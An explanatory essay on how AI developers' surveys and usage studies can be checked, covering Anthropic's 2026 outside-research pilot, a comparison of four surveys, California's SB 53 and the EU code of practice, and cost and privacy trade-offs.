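Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a spring 2026 pilot in which outside research groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR used the company's records. Each group designed its own study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's own usage data.

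The researchers never saw a conversation. They wrote questions such as "What type of guidance is this person asking for?", and Claude answered them for every conversation in the sample. Software then grouped similar answers, dropped groups that were too small, and gave the researchers a description of each remaining group and its share of conversations. The Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations, people gave Claude consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo.

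The terms were better for the researchers than those of METR's risk report review. Anthropic could check their work for accuracy, user privacy, confidential information, and material that might help people misuse Claude. Otherwise, they could publish whatever they found, even if it was inconvenient for the company. Anthropic also released the data publicly, so others can test the conclusions.

Anthropic still had a lot of control. According to its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), Anthropic chose groups it already had relationships with, paid for the analysis of the conversations and made the final decision on what to share. It altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups of answers in each study because they described ways around its safeguards. It also removed all results for one of Oxford's questions because it suspected poor wording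 had produced misleading descriptions. Both reasons are sensible, but nobody outside the company can confirm them.

Errors in how Claude sorts conversations are hard to catch because nobody can read the originals. The researchers tested their questions on a public collection of chatbot conversations, but those are more casual than typical conversations with Claude, and some questions that had worked well on them gave misleading results on the Claude conversations. Anthropic warns that if a question asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will report problems even where there are none. A researcher could badly overstate harm this way, so outsiders need to see the wording of the questions put to Claude as much as the wording of those put to people.

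The pilot left out conversations from business customers, and for coding it covered only people who had let Anthropic train its models on their data. But unlike a survey of current users, logs include people who have since stopped using Claude, if they were active when Anthropic took the sample.

These results also can't show whether a particular person's survey answers match that person's conversations. Anthropic has made that comparison more feasible for interviews completed after March 23, 2026. It says it may combine those answers with summaries of how people use Claude, and may share the answers with outside researchers if respondents' choices allow it. The 81,000 interviews took place in December 2025, when Anthropic promised that only its own personnel with a need to know would have access to them. Sharing those answers with outsiders would break that promise, so a developer needs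 to plan for outside checks before interviews begin.

### Four surveys compared

The table applies the checks to four surveys, along with the question of how each one found its respondents.

| Check | Oregon and Washington borrowers | Anthropic's sixteen staff | 81,000 Claude users | METR's 349 technical workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How it found respondents | Random names from four lenders' lists | Anthropic chose them | Volunteers with Claude accounts | Emails, social media and METR's contacts |
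| Questionnaire public | Only some questions | No, but METR saw it | Main questions | Yes |
| Original answers public | Unweighted totals | Totals, in the system card | Only categories that Claude assigned, and selected quotations | Summary results, after 10 exclusions |
| Rule fixed in advance | None mentioned | No | None mentioned | Published scoring rule, but no date for it |
| Independent collection | A survey firm, paid by a lender-funded foundation | No | No, Claude did the interviews | Yes, METR sells no AI model |
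| Outside review of private material | None known | METR | None known | None known |
| Repeated elsewhere | No | Only at Anthropic, for a later model | No | Not yet |
| Record check of the answers | None for borrowers' finances | None published | None published | Public work of two respondents |

METR's survey is the most open of the four, but that doesn't make its sample representative. The Oregon survey chose its sample more carefully but disclosed less about its questions. The survey of sixteen staff received the closest outside review, partly because Anthropic had relied on it for a safety decision. None of the four has had answers checked against records for more than a handful of people.

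### What the law requires

No law requires a developer to publish a survey's questionnaire or its first answers. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers of advanced models to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model, and to say how far outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets, but they must explain the redactions as far as they can and keep the full version for five years.

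SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so a careless summary of a staff survey would probably not break the law. The state could fine a developer that knowingly invented a result.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most capable models send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, with test results and their reasons for considering the risk acceptable. They must also use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. The code mentions surveys as one way to gather information about risks, but it has no detailed rules on sampling or wording.

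Regulators in Brussels could therefore see more of a safety survey than the public does. A poll about staff productivity or users' hopes would mostly fall outside both sets of rules, unless the developer used it as evidence about a serious risk.

### Cost, confidentiality and staff privacy

Developers have good reasons not to run every check on every survey. Anthropic found its pilot slow and expensive, partly because staff had to review the results before sharing them. Its own researchers refine their questions over several weeks, but outsiders could not, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. A randomized trial can cost even more. That would be excessive for a poll about people's hopes for AI, but reasonable for a survey used to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards. Sharing a questionnaire that already exists adds little expense, so cost is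 a poor reason to withhold it.

Confidentiality is a stronger objection, and METR's judgment on the five redacted passages supports it. Staff may explain their answers by mentioning unreleased research that competitors would want to see. But a reviewer bound by a nondisclosure agreement can read such comments without publishing them. The developer needs the right to remove secrets from the review but not to stop it.

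Staff privacy is the hardest to reconcile with openness. If Anthropic had published each person's full set of answers, colleagues might have worked out who had reported a 700% productivity gain or who had said that the model could already replace a junior researcher. Publishing only the totals for each question protects those people, but it prevents readers from checking whether one person's answers contradict each other, the concern that led Anthropic to contact the five. An outside firm could check all sixteen sets of answers for contradictions and report how many it found on each side, without giving the names to anyone, including Anthropic.
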